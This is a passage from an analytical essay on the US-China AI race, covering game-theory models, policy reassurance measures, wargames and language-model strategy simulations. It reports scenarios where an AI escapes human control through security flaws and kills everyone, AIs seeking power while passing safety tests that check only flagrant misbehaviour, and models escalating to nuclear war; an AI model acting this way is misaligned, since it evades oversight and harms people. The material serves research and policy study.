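The signal does reveal the leader's type in one special case, when an aggressive leader is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival could catch up, that it would rather fight now. With these numbers, that fear must count for at least 30 in the leader's payoffs, and the penalty must be at least 80. Only the restrained leader then makes the promise.

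A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state with a decisive advantage, because other countries may no longer be able to punish it and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Governments also change. In the example, the lagging state attacks anyway if a leading state that is restrained today has more than a 30 percent chance of becoming aggressive. Patell and Guest apply this to penalties too, but a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state should also restrain one that becomes aggressive later. A change of government still matters if the penalty is too small, or if the new government wants dominance more than expected.

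Patell and Guest consider a long list of practical measures, the last three of which they call speculative.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeat its assurances and stress shared benefits, such as curing diseases | Promises cost nothing to make |
| Rules for AI models | Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave | Developers can't yet make models follow such rules reliably |
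| Hardware limits | Use chips that prevent AI from having certain dangerous capabilities | The technology may take years, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
| Appointments | Choose officials with a record of restraint | Power may change them |
| Rules for government use | Audit any removal of a model's safeguards and limit access to the result | The added friction is small |
| Secret weapons programmes | Give Congress fuller reports on weapons derived from AI | This could suggest that new weapons are coming |
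| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and tighten the reporting of covert action | Congress has not passed earlier reform bills |
| Escrow | Keep valuable assets, such as AI chips, in a country that could seize them | A large enough deposit may be politically impossible, and the leader might take it back by force |
| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
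| Automatic degradation | Arrange for its own key systems to shut down if it strikes first | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Patell and Guest also consider a rule that AI systems would pass on to their successors, like the one Delaney suggests, and add an objection from AI safety. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this rule would be designed to make that harder.

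They think no single measure would be enough, though several together might be. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it to trample China, reassuring China would be difficult, though major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They think real governments are much less certain, which makes reassurance easier.

With the numbers above, a lagging state that puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 80 percent attacks only if it thinks the chance of abuse is above 37.5 percent. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 50 percent, that threshold rises to 60 percent, and if it puts it below 30 percent, it never attacks. Modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and it may only have to last until the lagging state catches up.

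Beijing may also judge American intentions by people who don't speak for Washington. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Similarly, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, accused the CNAS report of openly discussing strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first, and stressed the think tank's links to former officials. The editorial may not reflect what Chinese leaders believe.

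### How much harm to expect

The leader might only impose worse terms of trade or win a territorial dispute, rather than end the lagging state's independence as the alarmed view assumes. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about what is at stake can win even if its army is weaker. A nuclear-armed lagging state is therefore likely to keep what it values most, but it could lose things it values less.

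New technology has decided smaller conflicts before. Fearon notes that the early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A lagging state without nuclear weapons can't rely on the auction, so it has more reason to fear coming second.

A government may also fear coming second more than its people do. Losing office could be the worst outcome for a ruler even if ordinary citizens would live tolerably under the new arrangement, and the ruler decides whether to attack. Fearon observes that Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any outside country cares about removing him.

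### If no one controls the winning system

All the estimates so far assume that the leader controls what it builds. If it doesn't, both states suffer, whichever came first. Roussel and colleagues use a four-variable model to combine this danger with the fear of coming second.

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
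- The cost of losing control, C, is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the stronger state wins.

In the model, two states each either race or pause, and one of them always wins. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, without that risk, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence slowly and safely. A lagging state that joins a pause will probably still come second.

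Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should also pause when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

If the rival races, it should pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with q, so the more likely a state is to lose, the worse a catastrophe has to be before it will pause. The table gives the values of C from the formulas for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

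| Capability gap | Lagging state's chance if both pause | Both race | Each pauses only if the other does | Leader pauses, lagging state races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 27% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 12% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

At a gap of 0.2, a leader that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 88 to 97 percent, which isn't worth much extra danger. A lagging state that races against a paused leader raises its chance from 12 to 38 percent. The leader can therefore be cautious when its rival has paused, but its caution gives the lagging state a chance to overtake it by racing.

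If the leader is racing, the lagging state has little reason to stop alone. At the same gap, stopping would cut its chance of winning from 12 to 3 percent but the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 14.6 percent, because the leader would almost certainly win anyway. The lagging state would stop only if losing control were more than 16 times as bad as a safe win is good. Tan's "suicide region" has a similar cause.

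A pause is easier when states fear coming second less. With a gap of 0.1, if W is cut from 1 to 0.7, both states pause once C is above 2.7, rather than 4.3. W reflects the same fear as the three estimates at the start, so credible restraint by the leader, or better protection for the lagging state, would make a pause easier for both.

More uncertainty also helps, as doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the same threshold to 1.4. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one state always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck affects the result. Their claim that doubt about the technology encourages restraint therefore needs a different model.

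They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite public warnings by leading researchers, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the leaders who would have to order a pause. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and commissioned some of the polling they cite.

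### What evidence would change the estimates

The clearest sign of a lasting lead would be a lag that kept growing as the leading state automated more of its AI research. Sytsma also recommends watching how quickly each country puts AI to use, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. Researchers at OpenAI similarly say that the characteristics most likely to affect international security include how AI spreads and which resources determine who can keep up. Reliable tracking of submarines and mobile launchers would raise the chance of a decisive advantage even if the lag stayed the same.

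The best evidence that the leader is unlikely to abuse its lead would be a restriction it couldn't easily undo, such as a large share of its AI chips sitting in a country that could seize them. The leader's treatment of weaker states without nuclear weapons would also be informative, because it could exploit them at little risk. If a new president weakened oversight of military AI, the lagging state would have reason to raise its estimate of the chance of abuse.

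The leader's demands while its advantage is still small can help a lagging state judge how much coming second would harm it. If the leader asks for market access or concessions on a disputed territory, second place may be bearable. Demands about who governs the lagging state would suggest that the alarmed view is right.

Accidents, and tests of whether developers can make AI systems follow their rules, would change estimates of the danger of losing control. But the two states might respond differently. With a gap of 0.2, if an accident raised both governments' estimate of C from 1 to 3, the leading state would pause while the lagging state would keep racing.

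## What people do when they play the race

The formal models calculate each government's best move from assumptions about what it wants. In a wargame, also called a tabletop exercise, people playing states or firms make the decisions in turn, while facilitators work out the consequences. Several groups now run wargames about the AI race, mostly with former officials, academics and AI researchers as players.

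The games differ in who decides what the lagging state does. In some, one team plays the United States and another plays China. In others, every player advises the American president and China's moves are scripted. Scripted games can show how Americans react when they fear losing their lead, but not whether a lagging state would attack.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University, co-created Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A larger group can add Google or another company. A game takes four to five hours, or about three when shortened. The designers also built an online version, but they find the board game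 more instructive.

A team has limited resources each turn, so spending more on making its AI capable leaves less for making it safe. A technology tree, like those in strategy video games, shows which breakthroughs lead to others. Teams can also act against one another.

The facilitators reviewed 43 games they had run over four years, almost 200 hours of play. Players repeatedly turned to espionage and cyberattacks. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and teams rarely cooperated. These patterns come from the facilitators' own experience of running the games, so they support rough descriptions of frequency better than percentages.

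Spying and hacking are natural choices for a team that is behind because they take few resources and are deniable. Stealing a rival's model also shortens the team's lag, unlike destroying it.

The frequent ties are harder to interpret. If rivals usually arrive together, a lagging state has less to fear from the leader and less reason to attack. But theft may have produced some of the ties, in which case a state that gave up spying would fall behind. Because the game moves in turns, any lead shorter than a turn also looks like a tie, though a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in reality.

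### A chip embargo in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session that Gruetzemacher moderated in Paris in 2025. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the world's most advanced chip factories.

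The American team tried to lengthen its lead, and this gave the lagging state a stronger motive to use force, as the logic of preventive attack predicts. But it was the moderator who linked the embargo to the invasion. TIME does not describe the Chinese team deciding to invade, so the episode is better evidence of what the game's designers expect than of what a Chinese government would do.

Later in the game, further breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and no team spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator warned the players that catastrophe was now a matter of time, even if they avoided a war, and that they might have a chance if they worked together, but they kept racing. Eventually one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and killed everyone with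 new nanotechnology.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that is only slightly ahead has little room for caution. The Paris players were even less cautious. They spent nothing on precautions after a warning, though they could have agreed to slow down together.

The rules of Intelligence Rising reflect the views of the people who run it. TIME notes that the nonprofit behind the game employs researchers who expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it very likely to be dangerous. If they are wrong, the game has little relation to reality. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with a "more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. The game can teach that well and still be a poor guide to how often a race ends in disaster.

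### Two attempts at a pause

The AI Futures Project runs exercises in which one person plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a set that includes good, dangerous and mixed ones. One participant has described two of the exercises they played in. The main difference between them was which country was worried about AI.

One exercise was loosely based on the project's Plan A proposal for a long international pause. The American government was unusually competent and worried, and it led an agreement to stop development for as long as possible. China had little choice about the terms. It tried to rally support for a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

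In the other exercise, Optimal China, Beijing was the competent and worried player, and regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The remaining players behaved as they expected their governments, companies and campaigners to behave in real life. Although China could lead the world in safety and devote all its resources to closing the gap in computing power, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading laboratory that didn't care about an AI takeover, and the AIs won easily.

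The truce calculation used for Goldstein and Salib's proposal helps explain the difference. Suppose again that winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a truce 0.7. Suppose also that an AI takeover is worth 0, that a truce prevents it, and that the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning the race if no takeover happens.

| American estimate of the takeover risk | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Does the United States accept a truce worth 0.7? |
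|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | No |
| 22% | 0.70 | 0.08 | Indifferent |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.07 | Yes |

China accepts the deal in every row and would accept far worse terms. Its fear of a takeover barely affects the outcome, because it expects to lose the race and would prefer a deal anyway. Whether there is a truce depends on the American estimate of takeover risk.

Optimal China's players had trouble raising that estimate. The AI in the game sought power within some ethical limits. The American laboratories' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. Washington therefore probably lacked the evidence most likely to change its mind. The AIs were also persuasive and exploited any conflict between humans to advance their goals.

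One American company's AIs made up about 20 percent of all AIs at the start and more than half at one point, and the five largest groups of AIs held roughly 90 percent of the world's computing power. Even when China was worried, it could do little about systems it didn't run.

At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan even more valuable. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add five a month, a month of production is 5 percent of the total. If strikes destroy 80 units, the same production is 25 percent of what remains. A lagging state that attacked data centres could therefore turn a contest over laboratories into a contest over Taiwan. China might welcome that, since it is much closer to the island, but the United States could not easily concede it.

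The organisers think China's players could have been bolder. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. One organiser wants to play it again with China pressing harder for a deal from the start. Earlier pressure might have worked better, because threats such as withholding minerals are weak if the race ends before factories run short.

The evidence is two games, one of each type. If the worried country's choice made no difference and humans won half of all games, the same pair of results would occur by chance one time in four. The leverage explanation is convincing mainly because it agrees with the bargaining models, which predict that a leader far ahead will refuse a deal.

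### A Chinese crash programme

RAND has the largest programme of AI wargames. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run "hundreds" of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and academics for disruption by advanced AI. Many take place on a platform called Infinite Potential, and the reports share its name. In the centre's newsletter, Rich Girven describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to an area of policy that is still largely speculative.

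RAND's report covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The committee works out what is happening, discusses options from its staff and recommends a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a test that it claimed represented AGI.

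China races to catch up in this scenario because RAND's designers decided it would. The timing is plausible. If China were seven to nine months behind and reached AGI in 12 months, American companies on the same path would reach it in three to five months. China could get there first only if a crash programme beat that trend, and the players couldn't rule that out. They had to judge whether the Chinese timeline was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true.

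Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. Some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would mean cutting short the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

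This is some of the most useful evidence from any of the games. Everyone faced the same scenario, so prior beliefs, rather than the script, can explain why two people in the same room disagreed. This supports Karl Mueller's argument that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A lagging state might therefore learn more about the danger it faces from who holds office in Washington than from the size of the American lead.

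### When the United States is behind

The Cyber Surprise scenario put American players in the position China usually holds. According to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. The participants again played the Principals Committee.

The scenario begins when American intelligence discovers LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that can analyse, write and repair software automatically. As it comes online, China patches its networks at unprecedented speed, and American spies start to lose access they have had for years. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it. China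 may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, including sabotaging the Chinese system and using whatever access to Chinese networks remained. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, and some thought this justified the risk of retaliation.

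Former US officials, whose country usually leads, therefore reasoned much as the theory of preventive attack predicts for a lagging state. In the terms of the earlier example, the share that the United States could win by acting now was falling every day as China closed the holes in its networks. The players also chose sabotage and theft, which the theory favours over war because they are much cheaper. CNAS has also advised Washington to prepare the option of stealing the model.

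However, the scenario mixes two motives, because a government under cyberattack may want to hit back even if it isn't worried about falling behind. A cleaner test would give one group of players LING MAO without the attacks and another group the attacks without LING MAO.

The players in Cyber Surprise also lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and how far comparable American models had progressed, and they never established who was responsible for the attacks. They recommended sabotage anyway, although critics of MAIM argue that poor intelligence makes the threat of sabotage less credible. The players' willingness to act makes MAIM's threat more believable but also more dangerous, since a lagging state might carry it out against a rival that had done nothing to deserve it.

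### When the other side strikes first

In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, China runs an information campaign against the United States that exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games covers seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026.

The players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They worried that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses wouldn't be enough. They concluded that the campaign succeeded because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing.

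The last step in Delaney's estimate of whether MAIM would work is that the United States backs down after an attack. The players' difficulties suggest instead that Washington would neither back down nor retaliate for some time, because it couldn't tell whom to blame. A lagging state would gain a delay but not a negotiation, because it can't bargain over an attack that it denies making.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior policymakers played cabinet members in a crisis involving AI. The players lost their leverage once a rival model appeared that anyone could download. Countries far behind the frontier gain little from pressuring one developer if a second gives away a similar model. China, which releases most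 of its best models for download, can weaken other countries' leverage in this way without intending to.

### Games about attacking first

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduces Breakwater, a game its researchers built to study when competitors in the AI race might use preventive cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. They also want to learn how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect a player's tolerance for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

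In Breakwater's premise, a country can attack either to secure a lead or to stop the other side from reaching AGI first, so both countries have a reason to strike. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to be more willing to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A game in which only the lagging state could attack would therefore leave out what they consider the larger danger.

RAND sensibly calls the results of the early plays "initial observations and hypotheses". Later plays can test Burdette and Demelash's four factors. They can also show what people do when the factors favor different choices, for instance when sabotage would probably succeed but the rival seems peaceful.

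Another RAND game, Tsunami, continues into the period when countries deploy AGI. Players lead nations that must absorb the technology while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems (*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, RAND, 2025). The designers assume that leaders won't be able to think about the race in isolation. A lagging state with a weak economy or an unpopular government may have less attention and money for catching up than it would in a model of two rivals.

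Domestic trouble affects the leading state's choices too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal disruption covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026, most with 10 to 16 players. Players saw that adopting AI quickly to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down risked losing economic and geopolitical ground, and they found no easy answer. If real American leaders feel the same pressure, the race might slow without a lagging state having to bargain for it, though it could hardly count on this.

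### How much weight the games can bear

The table lists the games with a clear role for the state that is behind, and who decided what that state did.

| Game | Runs | State behind | Who decided its moves | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures exercise with a worried United States | 1 | China | Players | Failed with a counterproposal, then joined the pause |
| Optimal China | 1 | China | Players | Sought a pause and failed |
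| Two Moonshots | 6 | China | RAND's script | Began a $200 billion crash programme |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | United States | Players | Many urged sabotage or theft |

People made decisions for the lagging state in only eight of the runs in the table, and in six of those the state was the United States. Intelligence Rising adds many more games, but the facilitators' review describes how teams behaved in general and doesn't separate leading teams from lagging ones.

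There are also fewer independent observations than players, because people in a session hear one another's arguments. Six sessions with a dozen people each are closer to six observations than to 72. If something never happens in six independent sessions, it could still happen in almost 40 percent of all such sessions, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 43 sessions without it, that upper limit falls to about 7 percent.

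RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control and its report on economic disruption each cover 26 games, but the total may be less than 52 because the reports may share games. The loss-of-control games were played between June 2025 and February 2026 across five scenarios. One of these scenarios, on business and civil society, also appears in the economic disruption report, and the dates overlap.

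**The players are mostly American or European.** Some RAND games include participants from Asia, but nobody has published a game in which serving Chinese officials play China. An American playing China has to guess how Beijing thinks, and may assume that it wants AGI as badly as Washington does. Kyle Chan has testified that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading useful AI, so this assumption could be wrong. If it is, the player would make China race harder and attack more readily than the real government might.

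Serving officials play these games mostly in private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began planning for AGI across government agencies in 2022. In White House meetings, officials from the defence, state, energy and commerce departments tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't disclose how the exercises ended.

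**Facilitators often determine how the game ends.** In Paris, the moderator told the players that without safety research a catastrophe was a matter of time, and one then occurred. Designers also shape the outcome, less visibly, when they decide how likely a cyberattack is to succeed. If hacking takes few resources and works reliably under the rules, players will hack.

**Players don't face the consequences of their choices.** Real leaders who ordered sabotage would worry about war, their own survival in office and the next crisis. A two-hour game also has no next round, so it lacks the threat of later punishment that usually supports cooperation. Both features probably make players bolder than governments would be. But former officials who play in front of colleagues may want to look responsible, which could sometimes make them more cautious than governments.

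Researchers know how to run more informative games. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, distinguishes teaching and exploratory games from analytic ones, in which designers control the variables and run the game many times to test particular hypotheses, as in a scientific experiment. By that standard, most AI wargames are exploratory.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes much closer to an experiment. In it, 580 players played a crisis game about cyber weapons and nuclear forces, which tested, among other hypotheses, whether uncertainty about technology leads states to strike first. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable felt no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. Players who were very confident in their own cyber weapons were more willing to attack the other side's nuclear forces. In 2023, the Center for Strategic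 and International Studies went further and ran its crisis games as a randomised trial with experienced national security professionals (*Algorithmic Stability*).

Nobody has applied this method to the question of when a lagging state attacks. A simple version would use one crisis and vary only the lag, putting the state six months behind in half the sessions and 18 months behind in the other half. If the short lag led to attacks in 20 percent of sessions and the long one in 50 percent, researchers would need about 40 sessions of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 10 players a session, that is around 800 people. This is feasible, since RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, though across many different scenarios. Language models are appealing as players partly because it is hard to find that many experts.

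### Findings that survive a change of game

The most consistent finding is that players choose covert action. Teams in Intelligence Rising spied and hacked, and the American players in Cyber Surprise wanted to sabotage or steal LING MAO. The two games have different designers, rules and participants, and players chose their own moves in both. Open force was much less prominent, apart from the missile strikes on data centres in Optimal China. This is consistent with the argument that preventive attack makes sense only if the attacker loses little by it, although the games' rules may make covert action look easier than it is.

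Restraint depended on the leading state. The two AI Futures exercises ended in opposite ways because the United States wanted different things, and the safety-minded players in Two Moonshots could recommend an understanding with China because they were advising the stronger side. Nothing in these games suggests that a lagging state can persuade an unworried leader to pause. However, the evidence isn't strong, because China has tried this only once in the published accounts, with nine months to spare.

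Players also had poor information in nearly every game, but this deserves less weight because RAND's designers wrote it into their scenarios. How players responded is more informative. In Cyber Surprise they leaned towards action, which suggests that secrecy may not protect a leading state from sabotage.

Players' beliefs mattered most when they considered taking risks. In Two Moonshots, people who expected a lasting first-mover advantage wanted to move faster and accept more danger. In the nuclear game, fear of being vulnerable didn't drive players to strike first, but confidence that their own weapons would work made them more aggressive. American players in Cyber Surprise both feared a lasting loss of power and still had working access to Chinese networks. A lagging state that fears the future may be much less dangerous if it has no promising way to attack than if it has recently found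 one.

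## What simulations with language models add

Testing whether a longer lag makes a state more likely to attack would take about 800 human players. Language models could play the same number of games within hours. A researcher describes the situation in a prompt, the model replies with a move, and a program works out the result and sends the model the new situation.

Researchers can change one feature of the game and hold the rest fixed, which is hard with people because no two groups of former officials are alike. They can also ask each model to write down its reasons before it moves, though these may not describe what produced the move.

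Nobody seems to have published a simulation in which a language model plays the lagging state in an AI race. Existing simulations cover abstract games, nuclear crises and races between companies, so they apply to a lagging state's choices only by analogy.

### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, models the decision to strike first as a minimal game. In each period, two players simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player's best outcome is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the other attacks. Gan's prisoner's dilemma has the same order of payoffs, but in Chupilkin's game nobody can punish an attacker in a later round.

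The players were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. They didn't know that games lasted at most 10 periods. Chupilkin varied this baseline one feature at a time, by adding a third player, announcing that there would be exactly 10 periods, or letting players post public messages. Each model played 20 games under each of the four conditions, for 320 in all.

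| Condition | Games ending in war | Games with an attack in period 1 | Games with one attacker | Games with several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 64% | 31% | 34% |
| Three players | 81% | 74% | 18% | 64% |
| Two players, exactly 10 periods | 100% | 75% | 35% | 65% |
| Two players with messages | 43% | 41% | 34% | 9% |

Adding players made early attack more likely, partly because a third player could also start a war. If players chose independently and each model attacked as readily as it did against one rival, about 71 percent of the three-player games would have ended in war. The extra player therefore explains about six points of the 16-point rise in the share of games ending in war, and the other 10 reflect a greater readiness to attack. The share of players who attacked rose from 49 to 62 percent.

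The war rate went up for all four models, but Sonnet accounted for most of the 10-point rise. It never attacked when it had one rival, but went to war in six of its 20 games when it had two. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini could rise only slightly, since at least 90 percent of their two-player games already ended in war. A third player also made restraint riskier under the rules, because an attack by either rival produced the worst result.

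The models' stated reasons fit this. In the two-player game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet wrote that a long run of peaceful periods was worth more than a single gain. Chupilkin sorted the explanations by recurring phrases. Precaution or pre-emption was the main argument in 28 percent of explanations with two players and 34 percent with three, while the hope of continued cooperation fell from 51 to 41 percent.

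Those percentages probably understate how often fear of attack decided a game. Players wrote one entry per period, so a peaceful two-player game produced 20 entries and one that went to war in period 1 produced two. By my count, the peaceful games produced about 84 percent of the two-player entries, although they were 35 percent of the games.

Announcing the number of periods led to war every time. Neither player has a reason to hold back in period 10, the last one, because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect an attack in period 10, they have no reason to hold back in period 9 either, and so on back to the start. Gemini worked through this argument explicitly, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. A date by which everyone expected superintelligence might put similar pressure on a lagging state, though no government will have a date that precise.

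The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Players could read a message only in the period after someone posted it, and all but one of the wars began in period 1, so war became rarer before anyone had read a message. The players may have expected to build trust later, or the mere mention of messages in the prompt may have made them more cooperative.

Messages mainly got rid of mutual attacks. One-sided attacks, in which one player held back and its rival attacked anyway, were about as common as without messages and occurred in a third of the games. Some GPT-5 players proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one period ahead, but nothing in the game could enforce such a rule.

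All the players in these games are equally strong throughout, so the games are about pre-emptive attack and provide little evidence about preventive attack.

### What losing models did

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put models in positions closer to a lagging state's. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. One power had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

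Even when losing, no model in 329 turns chose any of the eight forms of concession on the menu, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

Losing models escalated further when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, partly because its rivals learned to predict its restraint. With a deadline it won six of eight, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond threatening strategic nuclear strikes. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a wide nuclear campaign on the 19th.

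A lagging state also faces a kind of deadline if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon. If governments behaved like GPT-5.2, a state's past restraint would be poor evidence of what it would do near the end of a race. But each deadline in the simulations had its own scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

Threats worked poorly in these games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Delaney estimated that under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the United States would back down 60 percent of the time after effective Chinese action. Payne's 25 percent figure is only a weak reason to doubt that estimate, because Delaney was thinking mostly of sabotage and of leaders who would fear for their own lives.

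Some of Payne's scenarios involve a rising power and a declining one, so they best match the theory of preventive attack. The argument for acting now before the balance shifts appeared in all of these games, but the scenario may have prompted it. A rising power would normally gain by waiting, yet Claude, playing that role, justified a bold move by quoting its instructions, which said the opportunity "may not come again".

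### Falling behind in a race between companies

In the closest published simulation to a lagging state's position, the players are companies that can neither attack nor make a deal. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had models choose each round between Safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize but may lose everything, with a probability that rises with the winner's share of Unsafe choices.

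In races of three to five companies, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that people who played a two-player version also took more risks when they fell behind. This fits the argument that a lagging state is more tempted to cut corners, but the game's rules encourage unsafe choices. Only a winner can suffer the setback, so a company that expects to lose risks little by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real laboratory can cause an accident even when it is behind.

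The pattern also disappeared when Pham and colleagues changed the prompt to describe the company's executive as a keen risk-taker. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. This difference may arise because Unsafe choices put a company in front, rather than because leading makes a model reckless. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in both positions.

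In the models Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Being last instead of first changed GPT-5-nano's choices by about 13 points. A simulated lagging state's behaviour might therefore depend more on a sentence describing its leader than on its position in the race.

A model playing a lagging state also has to recognize that it is behind. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out where the race stood only 37 percent of the time. Stronger models would probably do much better, but the same check is worth running on any model that plays a state.

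### Whether models choose as people do

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with graduate students at American universities. The students had played countries, companies and agencies in four simulations, on the Middle East, the US-China-Taiwan dispute, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models got the same briefings and menus.

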